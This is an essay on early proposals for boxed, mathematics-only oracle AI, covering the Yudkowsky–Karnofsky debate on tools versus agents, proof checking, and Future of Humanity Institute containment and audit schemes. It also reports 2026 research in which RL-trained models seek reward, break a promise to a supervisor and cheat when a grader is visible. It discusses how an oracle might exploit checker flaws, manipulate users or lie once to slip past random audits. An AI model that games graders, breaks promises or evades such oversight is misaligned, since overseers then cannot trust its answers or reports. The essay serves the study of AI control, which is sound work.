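# Early proposals for boxed AI that answers only mathematical questions, and what became of them

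## Oracles, boxes and formal questions

A mathematics-only oracle is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human mathematician, that only answers mathematical questions. Between about 2008 and 2015, several writers on the risks of advanced AI asked whether people could safely run such a system before anyone knew how to give an AI good values. The idea is attractive because a mathematical question can leave out people and the physical world, and because a simple program can check a proof that took great ability to find. People could therefore rely on a checked proof without trusting the machine that produced it.

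Most of the discussion took place in a small circle. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and that the institute later turned to the dangers of such an AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, citing possible confusion with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how the institute started a group blog in 2006 that led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about oracles appeared. AI safety became a main subject at the institute only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter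 on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

These writers mostly pictured an advanced AI as an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives every possible outcome o a number U(o). For each possible action a, the agent estimates the probability P(o | a) of each outcome, then takes the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. The writers also expected such an agent to keep improving its own design, with each version better than the last at making the next, until it far surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom's well-known illustration is a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering. Burden et al. point out that all this rests on an assumption, since humans are generally intelligent and do not obviously maximise anything. But anyone who accepts the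 assumption has a strong reason to look for an AI that never acts in the world.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

An oracle is an AI whose only intended effect on the world is to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom, and by December 2005 people on a mailing list about advanced AI treated the idea as his. When one of them called it Bostrom's preferred option, Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that this might be too strong. He explained that it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering questions under a few simple constraints than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. His rough version was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print it on ten pages.

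In computability theory, "oracle" also means an imaginary black box that instantly solves some problem, even one that no program could solve. Bostrom's oracle is a computer system with ordinary limits on what it can compute. A commenter on Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, complained about the conflicting meanings.

A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own initiative, in pursuit of broad, long-term aims. *Superintelligence* compares these types as different approaches to controlling an AI, since each could imitate the others. Neither word implies a particular level of power. In *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) noted that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would still count as a sovereign.

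Tool AI is software that computes and displays results for a person to use, without acting on them itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in a 2012 essay that Grace (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence 16*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then presents the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

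For a passenger's journey, a tool lists the routes with their scores, while an oracle answers the question "Which way is quickest?" A genie drives the passenger to the door and waits, and a sovereign runs the region's traffic year after year as its aims require. The distinction between tool and oracle is the hardest to maintain. Karnofsky wanted to keep them separate because the oracles he had seen discussed were agents with a utility function, either confined or carefully designed to want to give helpful answers. Grace, summarising Bostrom, says an oracle can be either a tool with no goals or an agent that can act only by answering.

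A box is a set of physical and software barriers meant to confine an AI's effects to an approved output channel. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, lists some physical measures: a cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, and no arms or other moving parts. It adds limits on information, such as resetting the system after every run or cutting its vocabulary to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The paper also defines an oracle as a confined AI that people can reach only through text, so its definition of an oracle includes the box. The two ideas are separable, since a search engine answers questions without a box, and someone could put a would-be sovereign in a box without changing its aims.

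### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal question is written in a formal language, so that a correct answer is defined without reference to people or the world. By contrast, "What is the best treatment for malaria?" has no definite answer until somebody decides what "best" means, and even then the answer depends on facts about bodies, drugs and money.

Such a question is posed within a formal system, which has symbols, rules for combining them into statements, some statements taken as starting points (the axioms), and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference.

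A fragment of arithmetic is enough for an example. Let 0 stand for zero and let S mean "the number after", so that S0 is one and SS0 is two. Two axioms govern addition, for any numbers x and y: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). The only rule of inference allows anyone to replace one side of an established equation with the other, wherever it occurs. A proof that one plus one is two then takes three lines:

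1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). This is the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0. This is the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0. This is line 1 with S0 in place of S0 + 0, as line 2 permits.

A proof checker is a program that mechanically checks whether each step of a written proof follows the rules. Here it would match the first two lines against the axioms and confirm the replacement in the third. If the last line ended in SSS0, the program would reject the proof. The procedure doesn't depend on what numbers are, or on who wrote the proof or why.

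Serious mathematics needs stronger axioms. The standard choice is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject. The oracle that Yudkowsky et al. discuss in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is named after it. Proofs in ZF can be enormously longer than three lines, but checking them is the same kind of work. The checker establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot establish whether the statement captures what the person asking had in mind.

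Finding a proof is a different kind of task. A computer stores a proof as a string of binary digits, and there are 2^n strings of length n. For n = 100 that is about 10^30. A machine that tested a billion strings every second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. At the usual eight digits per character, a hundred digits hold only about a dozen characters. The toy proof above takes 31 characters without its spaces and comments, which makes it one of more than 10^74 strings of the same length.

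Checking one candidate, by contrast, takes time roughly in proportion to its length. If the length doubles, checking takes about twice as long, while the number of candidates is squared. Mathematicians and good programs find proofs by ruling out nearly all of the candidates without looking at them, and skill in mathematics consists largely of doing this well. An oracle would supply that skill. The people who receive the proof can check it without having the skill themselves, as long as they have a checker they trust and enough time to run it. A proof is therefore the standard example of an answer that may be hard to find but is easy to check.

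The advantage holds only when the search finds a proof. A failed search settles very little, because the statement may be false, its shortest proof may be too long to find, or the axioms may be unable to prove or refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent system of this kind strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains such undecidable statements. A bare "yes" from an oracle also settles very little, because without the proof the checker has nothing to read.

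### Four meanings of "mathematics only"

Calling an AI "limited to mathematics" can mean that its goals are mathematical, that it knows only mathematics, that people ask it only mathematical questions, or that it may output only mathematics. A system can have any one of these restrictions without the others.

A system whose utility function counted only proved theorems would have a purely mathematical aim, but it might still have read most of the Internet. More computers would let it prove more theorems, so its aim would favour acquiring them. LessWrong describes the extreme case, an oracle that turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to improve its answers.

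A developer might limit what a system knows by training it only on mathematical texts. A later proposal, STEM AI, similarly confines training to science, engineering or mathematics so that the system need not model people. A system that knew nothing about people, and had never been trained on a sentence of English, could still pursue some goal of its own. Restricting the training data also does not guarantee ignorance. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a very capable system could deduce a great deal from the questions themselves.

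A limit on questions is the easiest to build. A web form could accept only statements in the language of ZF. But the system behind the form might be a general-purpose chatbot, which would retain everything it had learned about human beings. The form would not restrict replies either, so the system could answer a formal question with a page of persuasive English.

Closing that gap requires limiting the output. A filter could release only text that passes a proof checker. A stricter filter would give a one-bit answer that reveals only whether the system produced a valid solution. But short answers do not restrict the questions to mathematics, since "Will this bank fail within a year?" can also be answered yes or no. The Future of Humanity Institute paper suggested limiting replies to three words for oracles of every kind. According to the paper, this should slow an attempt at manipulation but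 would not stop the system from influencing people through the content of its answers.

A pocket calculator meets all four conditions, which may be why they seem to belong together. It has no aims and no knowledge of people, accepts only arithmetic and displays only digits. Its designers needed no special effort to achieve this, because the device can do so little. If a system could prove what human mathematicians cannot, its developer would have to secure each restriction separately and find separate evidence that it held.

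### Five premises

The case for building a mathematics-only oracle rests on five premises, but each proposal depends on some more than others. For instance, a design that passes every output through a proof checker can tolerate some doubt about the system's aims, while STEM AI depends much more on limits to what the system knows.

1. The system can answer questions without aims of its own. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, reported this as the usual opening remark of people who reinvent the oracle: "It wouldn't need any goals at all."
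2. People can check its answers, so that they need not trust the system that produced them.
3. The answers are useful enough to matter. Writers set this bar at different heights. Bostrom's message of 2005 mentioned drugs to cure cancer and advice on how to develop more ambitious AI safely, while the summary of the ZF oracle on Arbital asks for something that could "save the world".
4. Developers can keep the system ignorant of people, including how they think and what would persuade them.
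5. Correct answers do no harm, whoever receives them and whatever they go on to do with them.

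## Whether a system can answer questions without pursuing goals

In August 2008 Yudkowsky argued against the premise that a system can answer questions without aims of its own. Karnofsky revived the premise in 2012, using map software as his model. Neither said much about mathematics, although a theorem prover is about the clearest test of it. The dispute has since shifted from proposed designs to trained language models, in which researchers can measure some of what the two men could only argue about.

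### The argument of 2008

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that a system needs goals even to answer questions. Nearly every possible arrangement of a computer's memory is junk, and only a minute fraction would hold, say, a correct cure for a disease. He calls the work of finding that fraction optimisation, and measures its power by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. An oracle would have to optimise when deciding what to learn, interpreting raw data, choosing a reply, and rewriting its own code until it was intelligent enough to give useful answers. He concludes that the system "needs goals in order to decide how to think", even if nobody gives it a goal in the everyday sense.

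He thinks people overlook this because they can answer a question without being aware of wanting anything. Someone who tells a stranger that it is 7:30, for example, relies on a watch they bought, a turn of the head they learned in infancy, and a brain that natural selection shaped over a very long time. People who imagine an oracle by analogy with that person leave these things out.

A system with the goal of answering hard questions will tend to adopt subgoals that help it answer, such as finding efficient methods, improving its own code and acquiring more information, even if nobody tells it to. Yudkowsky worries that strong optimisation produces things nobody planned. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced people with drives of their own, who have altered much of the Earth's land. An oracle with a naive goal might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

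Designers might try to prevent this by giving infinite negative utility to any outcome in which the system affects the world except through its answers, but every action open to the system, including sitting idle, has some other physical effect. Thinking moves electrons and spins a hard disk, whose gravity shifts nearby objects by a minuscule distance, and chaotic processes such as the weather can later magnify that shift. The expected utility of every action, the sum of P(o | a) × U(o), is therefore minus infinity, so the designers have failed to define what the system will do. A finite penalty would restore the ranking of actions, but the designers would have to specify which effects count, and how much. Yudkowsky doubts that "except by answering questions" marks a natural boundary, since physics has no basic category for programmers, questions or what the programmers meant.

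Even a system that only answered questions could affect the world a great deal through its answers. In his 2005 message, Bostrom quotes Michael Wilson, another member of the mailing list, who warned that people who ask an oracle for a plan of action allow it to optimise reality through them. Yudkowsky makes the related complaint that an oracle that doesn't care about the results of its advice has no reason to warn anyone about them.

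Yudkowsky did not rule out an oracle. He wrote that restricting an AI to answers was itself a large problem, of the same kind as giving an AI good values. In the comments, he described the best version of an oracle as one whose builders had skipped none of that work, and said that about once a year he asked himself how much safety the restriction would then add. LessWrong's later summary of the argument, that all oracles will be agent-like, is broader than his own conclusion.

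### A predictor that halts

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the most useful objection in the same comments. He described a machine that takes in data, updates one huge probability distribution and halts. People could then use the distribution to estimate, for example, the chance of one event given another. He compared the machine to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer. Compression and prediction are nearly the same task, because a program that predicts the next part of a file well can also store the file in less space. Nothing in such a machine would make it try to get information or develop subgoals. Legg accepted that it would be dangerous once people were involved, since they might, for instance, notice that it would predict better if they let it collect its own data.

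Yudkowsky answered that to match a superintelligence, the predictor would have to search among arbitrary programs for some that explained its data, and run them. One of those programs might predict well because it contained a self-improving AI. Legg replied that he had in mind fixed statistical methods that run no arbitrary code. When Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, Legg conceded that his simplest version could not, though another method might approximate their effect. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could not infer them fell well short of an oracle.

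He doubted that anything as passive as Legg's machine could be powerful enough to matter, but he did not show that the machine would have goals. Whether such a machine could be that powerful depends on what particular methods can do, and in 2008 there was little evidence either way.

### Karnofsky's map and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a post that presents one of his criticisms for separate discussion, quotes his claim that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. An observer could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, but the function would not describe how the software works.

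In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the institute, Karnofsky had sketched a far more capable version as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome and calculate its utility.
3. Keep the action with the highest utility.
4. Report that action, with an interface through which the user can explore its predicted effects.

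Since an agent could share the first three steps, Karnofsky's whole claim to safety rests on the last line.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky noted that the sketch's second step is impossible as written because nobody can examine all possible actions. Real planners use shortcuts, so their plans depend on those shortcuts as well as on the utility function. Good shortcuts can also require a lot of original thought. For example, people now know how to solve any position of a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but no human brain finds such solutions by ordinary planning. Computer scientists worked on the mathematics for decades and then wrote a program to find the solutions. A planner that could outdo those scientists would have to do its own research and write its own code.

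He saw at least as much trouble in the fourth step. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may have no way to confirm this. They might then require plans to be understandable, but the program would need a measure of understanding it can calculate, such as how well the user's beliefs match the facts. The planner will then select its explanations for their effect on the user's mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports that death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the report true.

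In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested having a program calculate AIXI's best policy and print it by a fixed method that isn't driven by a utility function. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and only then act on it by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's models of the world can take any form, so there may be nothing in them that a fixed method could print in readable terms. Asking for a policy's "effects" doesn't help much, because every action has countless effects and a useful answer picks out the ones people care about. A plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a system that did not know music was valuable might not mention the loss.

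Karnofsky answered that developers solve such problems all the time. Google Maps doesn't process information the way its users do, but its interface shows them what it recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was weak. The program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and he argued that any one of its recommendations would be far harder to explain than a route.

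The two sides were generalising from different software, and neither had an example of the kind of system they were arguing about. Yudkowsky allowed that a planner which never modified itself might be possible, though he thought it unlikely. He objected that having a system show its plan instead of carrying it out leaves most of the hard work undone. This seems right for plans that affect people, but it is much less clear for proofs.

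### The same planner with a formal question

In his reply, Yudkowsky identifies four parts of Karnofsky's planner that nobody had explained how to build. The table compares what each part would involve for a practical plan and for a formal question.

| Part of the planner | Plan for the physical world | Proof of a formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of what the user wants | A model of the user's values | The statement itself, as the user wrote it |
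| Prediction of consequences | A model of the world, including people | None; a checker tests each candidate |
| Search that skips most options | Shortcuts, perhaps very sophisticated ones | Shortcuts, perhaps very sophisticated ones |
| Explanation to the user | Wording chosen for its effect on the reader | The proof, printed as it stands |

The program only has to search for a proof. The user can still write down the wrong statement, and a proof can still be too long for anyone to read, but the program does not have to assess either problem.

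A small theorem prover shows what the search consists of. Suppose it is asked to prove that S0 + S0 = SS0 in the earlier fragment of arithmetic. The program keeps a list of expressions it has shown to equal S0 + S0. It scores each one, for example by counting the remaining plus signs, then takes the most promising, applies the axioms wherever they fit, and adds the results to the list. From S0 + S0 it gets S(S0 + 0), and from that SS0, where it stops. The program has a target, and it finds that small target in a large space. A larger prover even has subgoals, in the sense that it will try to prove a helpful lemma first. But every option it compares is an expression, and obtaining more memory is never among them, because the axioms only turn expressions into other expressions. If the memory runs out, the program fails. On a computer a million times larger, it would compare many more expressions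 of the same kind.

This prover's criterion applies to strings and doesn't mention the world, so its designers never had to forbid outside effects and they avoid the puzzle about hard disks and gravity. A criterion such as "the number of theorems this machine will have proved by next year" ranks possible futures instead. A machine that chose its actions this way would have a reason to acquire more hardware, like the theorem-counting system described earlier, and to avoid being switched off. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* made this point about an oracle that valued its tally of verified predictions. In ordinary English both machines "aim to prove theorems", which is one reason the argument about goals has been so hard to state precisely.

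### Search and steering

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse drew a distinction that is relevant to the theorem prover. A system may be an optimiser because it solves an optimisation problem internally, or because it reliably pushes its surroundings towards some condition. Skalse's example of the first sense is a linear program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under given constraints, such as the cheapest diet with enough vitamins. It may do this extremely well without pushing its surroundings towards any condition. A simple learning agent may be an optimiser only in the second sense. It may consist of a table that records which action has produced the most reward in each situation, and so perform no internal search, yet it will steadily drive its environment in one direction.

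Skalse's main target was a passage on tools in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom grants that ordinary software is safe because it is weak, but sees two places where trouble could start once the search becomes powerful. One is the solution itself, which may meet the user's stated criterion in a way the user never intended. People who then follow the plan or build the device get the same bad result as if the machine had acted itself. Bostrom's evidence includes an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search instead produced a radio that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

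The other place is the search process. Sophisticated software might plan which areas to search, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing power. While looking for a plan likely to succeed, it might find one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. According to Skalse, Bostrom moves here from search to steering without explaining the step. Software that manages its own calculations very cleverly does not necessarily select outputs for their effect on the outside world. Skalse thought that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* moved between search and steering in the same way.

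I think the criticism is mostly right. The first half of the 2008 argument, about small targets in large spaces, establishes only that an oracle must search. The frightening second half, where the system gathers resources and resists interference, depends on steering. The argument needs a link between search and steering, and the theorem prover shows that greater search power alone does not provide one.

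One possible connection between answering questions and pursuing goals appears in Yudkowsky's reply to Legg, where a search that runs the programs it finds could start a program that pursues goals. A commenter responded with the example of a theorem prover that searches for compression programs and proves them efficient, and said it would never produce an AI that took over the Internet. This seems correct, since a prover can reason about a program without running it, but it may not hold once someone runs the program the prover recommends.

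Another candidate came from a commenter called Vladimir, who wondered why a computer running a complicated algorithm is usually as harmless as a rock. He offered a "semi-technical" guess that a system becomes invasive when its model of the world includes its own hardware and treats that hardware and everything outside it as parts of one computational process. Computing inside the box is then a special case of arranging matter. Legg found this plausible and added that the line between harmless and invasive systems might be very thin.

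Vladimir's guess also shows what Bostrom's second scenario would require. If the small prover can choose whether to spend a minute or an hour on a lemma, its options are still internal. If it also has an account with a cloud-computing company and a model of how rented machines would improve its chances, some of its options are now states of the world. A designer could decline to supply either the account or the model. That is reassuring only for a system that somebody designed piece by piece. In a large neural network, training determines what the system models and what it selects for, and developers find out afterwards.

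### Why people build agents anyway

Karnofsky expected AI to develop as tools because he thought most software naturally works by making suggestions. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky pointed out that most code acts without suggesting anything first, and that people notice the software that does make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car's stability control acts without the driver's, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

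Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have both economic and intellectual advantages over tools. A business that uses an agent will be faster and cheaper because a tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action. A system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to consult a database and how to adjust its own design. These choices make it better at prediction and inference, the tasks tools were supposed to handle. If so, a developer who insists on a tool will have a slower and less capable system than competitors who build agents.

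The economic part of Gwern's argument is weaker for mathematics, because a proof stays correct and nobody has to execute it in real time. The part about learning applies in full, but most of the choices it covers can be made within formal mathematics. A prover can set itself practice problems, decide which lemmas deserve more time and learn from its failures without acting outside its own computer. In Skalse's terms, these are improvements to search. Gwern's argument applies more strongly to a prover that would benefit from reading new papers, renting hardware or asking an expert, because a developer could gain from allowing each of those too.

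The argument also includes a prediction about how developers will train such systems, which has held up well. Many of the language models that now prove new theorems were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. So the question about goals becomes partly an empirical one about whether this training produces a model that simply solves problems or one that aims at the score.

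### Measuring whether a model aims at its score

The two possibilities look the same in a model that does well in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The method changes that belief and tests whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

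The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain feature and that some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers used documents because a capable model that is simply told what the grader prefers may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. In neutral tests the feature was a matter of programming style, such as the choice between two equivalent ways to write a loop.

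Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, give the measure as a subtraction:

grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it) − (rate of the feature when the preferences are reversed)

A model that ignores both parties scores about zero, and a model that sides with the other authority scores below zero. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to flatter one party each, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified the party every time. They also applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style feature, the average gap was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version.

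The main experiment used saved stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. Gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

The most striking results came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. At an early stage, it broke the promise in 40% of runs if the documents had said that graders reward finishing the task, and in 24% if they had said that graders reward honesty. Each rate comes from about 300 runs. At a late stage, the rates were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78. The late model's good behaviour depended heavily on what the documents had said graders reward.

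Some of the model's written reasoning fits this interpretation. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

This is the best evidence so far that training can supply something like the aim that the 2008 argument assumed, but it comes from one family of models, tested on programming and honesty. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, and it matters a good deal which features of a training run do.

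### What training on mathematics alone might select for

A trait can spread during training even if no grader checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. The equation's simplest form sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In training, success is the factor by which an update raises or lowers the probability of a behaviour.

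Suppose half of a model's attempts involve some habit, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. The average multiplier is 1 and its covariance with the habit is 0.1, so the habit's share rises from 50% to 60%. The rise is the same whether the habit caused the higher scores or merely accompanied them. In a small artificial model where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, traits correlated with reward rose, traits negatively correlated with it fell, and the equation closely matched both changes.

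*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, sets out a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose there are 10,000 training tasks. If they all come from one environment, all of them can reinforce a skill specific to it. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, only 100 tasks can reinforce each such skill, but all 10,000 can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

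*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler mathematical model, reached a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety will make it dominant by the end. The variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

This is mildly good news for a system trained only on mathematics. Mathematical problems are varied, but a proof checker grades all of them by the same fixed rule. General skill at proving theorems helps with every problem, so a habit of guessing what the grader will accept adds little. And if the system has never encountered the idea of a grader, it cannot be a reward-seeker under Højmark and colleagues' definition, however well it scores. I would put much less weight on this for a general language model that gets some final training in mathematics, because its earlier training will have covered graders, tests and rewards, and it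 may have acquired the habit there. None of these studies tested a system trained only on mathematics, so this is still a prediction.

An Anthropic experiment gives a hint of what a reward-seeking prover would do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks too. In ordinary situations it behaved no worse than the normal model. It refused to help with terrorism, and it refused to escape to the Internet when someone urged it to. But it would do such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

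An oracle attached to a proof checker always has a visible grader, so its users would only see how it behaves when graded. If the checker is sound, only a valid proof will pass, so aiming for the score amounts to trying to prove the theorem. If the checker has a flaw, a reward-seeking prover has an incentive to look for it, while a prover without that aim could find it only by accident. The premise about goals therefore depends on the premise about checking, at least for systems trained in this way.

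### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the most developed recent case for an AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but does not act. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. No single theory decides the answer:

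P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

If one theory has a probability of 0.7 and makes an event 90% likely, and its only rival has a probability of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely, the event's probability is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69%. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that calculates its answers this way cannot use them to pursue an agenda, because each question has one correct probability once the data and starting assumptions are fixed, and reporting a different one to influence somebody would be an error. They also expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct values, which would make a more capable system more trustworthy.

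This is recognisably Legg's predictor, but with an answer to the question about Newton's laws, since the new machine is supposed to produce explicit theories. Yudkowsky's rejoinder therefore applies here too. Nobody can sum over all theories, so a trained network has to approximate the sum, and the guarantee of a unique answer covers only the exact calculation. Depending on the training, the approximation's errors could be harmless noise or could be biased in some direction. Not rewarding the network for pleasing people removes one known source of trouble, which seems to me a real advantage over the models Højmark and colleagues tested.

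A Scientist AI might give a conjecture a probability of 97%, but that is not a proof that a proof checker could verify. To turn this predictor into a theorem prover, someone would have to add a search program that repeatedly queries it for the next step most likely to lead to a proof, then sends the finished attempt to the checker. The same kind of program could turn the same predictor into an agent by querying it for the next action most likely to make a company profitable and carrying out each answer.

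## Domain limits, checkable answers and the oracle in Superintelligence

In 2012 nobody knew whether a very capable AI would have its own aims, so some writers looked for safeguards that would still help if it did. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, examines many such safeguards. Two apply directly to mathematics: limiting what the oracle is good at, and asking only for answers that people can check. Bostrom returned to both in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*.

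### A narrow oracle

Armstrong and his colleagues thought that an oracle good at little besides the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, would pose less risk than a general one, "if such a restriction could be verified". Their main worry was that a very intelligent oracle could talk people into things, and a system that understands only fluids would be bad at that.

Such a restriction is hard to verify. Passing a test of persuasion shows that a system can persuade, but a system that fails may lack the ability, may have been given a poor test, or may have failed on purpose. Engineers who write a fluid simulator line by line can vouch for its limits because they know what they put in, whereas developers who train a large network would need evidence that many other abilities are missing.

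According to the paper, the ideal question is hard to solve but easy to check, such as a request to prove a complex theorem. People can then check the answer instead of verifying the machine, but checking a proof doesn't limit what else the machine might do.

The authors expected that human-centred fields would probably require general ability. For instance, a system has to model people to predict how they will respond to a new tax, and nobody can confirm the prediction mechanically. Many of the questions that people would most like to ask therefore have neither of the safeguards available for theorems.

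The institute's shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own, but it has no passage on narrow domains or mathematical proofs. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper's rough measure of difficulty is the length of the shortest full description of what the system must value. Human values need a very long description, so the paper estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

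That estimate is too favorable to oracles, because a full description of "answers accurately" would have to cover which facts are relevant and how to phrase them. The argument works much better for mathematics, since communists and libertarians accept the same proofs and a fairly short program can fully define a valid proof.

The shorter paper also makes the stronger claim about safety. It calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs and says there are strong grounds for steering research towards them. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box* says only that an oracle "might be safer", and adds that it remains potentially dangerous.

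### Auditing a thousand answers

The institute's researchers proposed an audit for cases where checking every answer would take too much work. People would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. After the oracle had answered, they would pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and test them exhaustively. They must not choose the sample earlier, because an oracle that could work out which answers would be tested might behave well only on those. According to the shorter paper, the audit would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people ask.

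A short calculation shows how much the audit can establish. Let e be the share of the oracle's answers that are wrong. One randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − e, so

P(all 1,000 checks pass) = (1 − e)^1000

This treats the checks as independent, which is accurate enough when the thousand are a small part of the total.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that all 1,000 checks pass |
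|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.004% |

An oracle that is wrong 0.3% of the time would pass the audit about one time in twenty. If every check passes, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. In general, if n checks all pass, the limit is about 3/n. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so the paper is right that the estimate holds however many questions people ask.

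But the audit estimates only the rate of errors. An error rate of 0.3% means 30 wrong answers in ten thousand and 3,000 in a million, and the audit counts a misplaced decimal and a lethal drug as one error each. Suppose an oracle answers a million questions and lies once, about the drug. Auditors who check a thousand answers at random have a 0.1% chance of including that one. To have a 95% chance of finding the lie, they would have to check 950,000 answers.

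The shorter paper also suggests that the risk of getting caught may push an oracle towards honesty. That risk would discourage frequent lying, but it would hardly discourage an oracle that needed to lie only once and stood to gain a great deal from it. The audit is a good defence against careless errors, which are more or less random, but a poor one against an opponent who can choose which answer to falsify.

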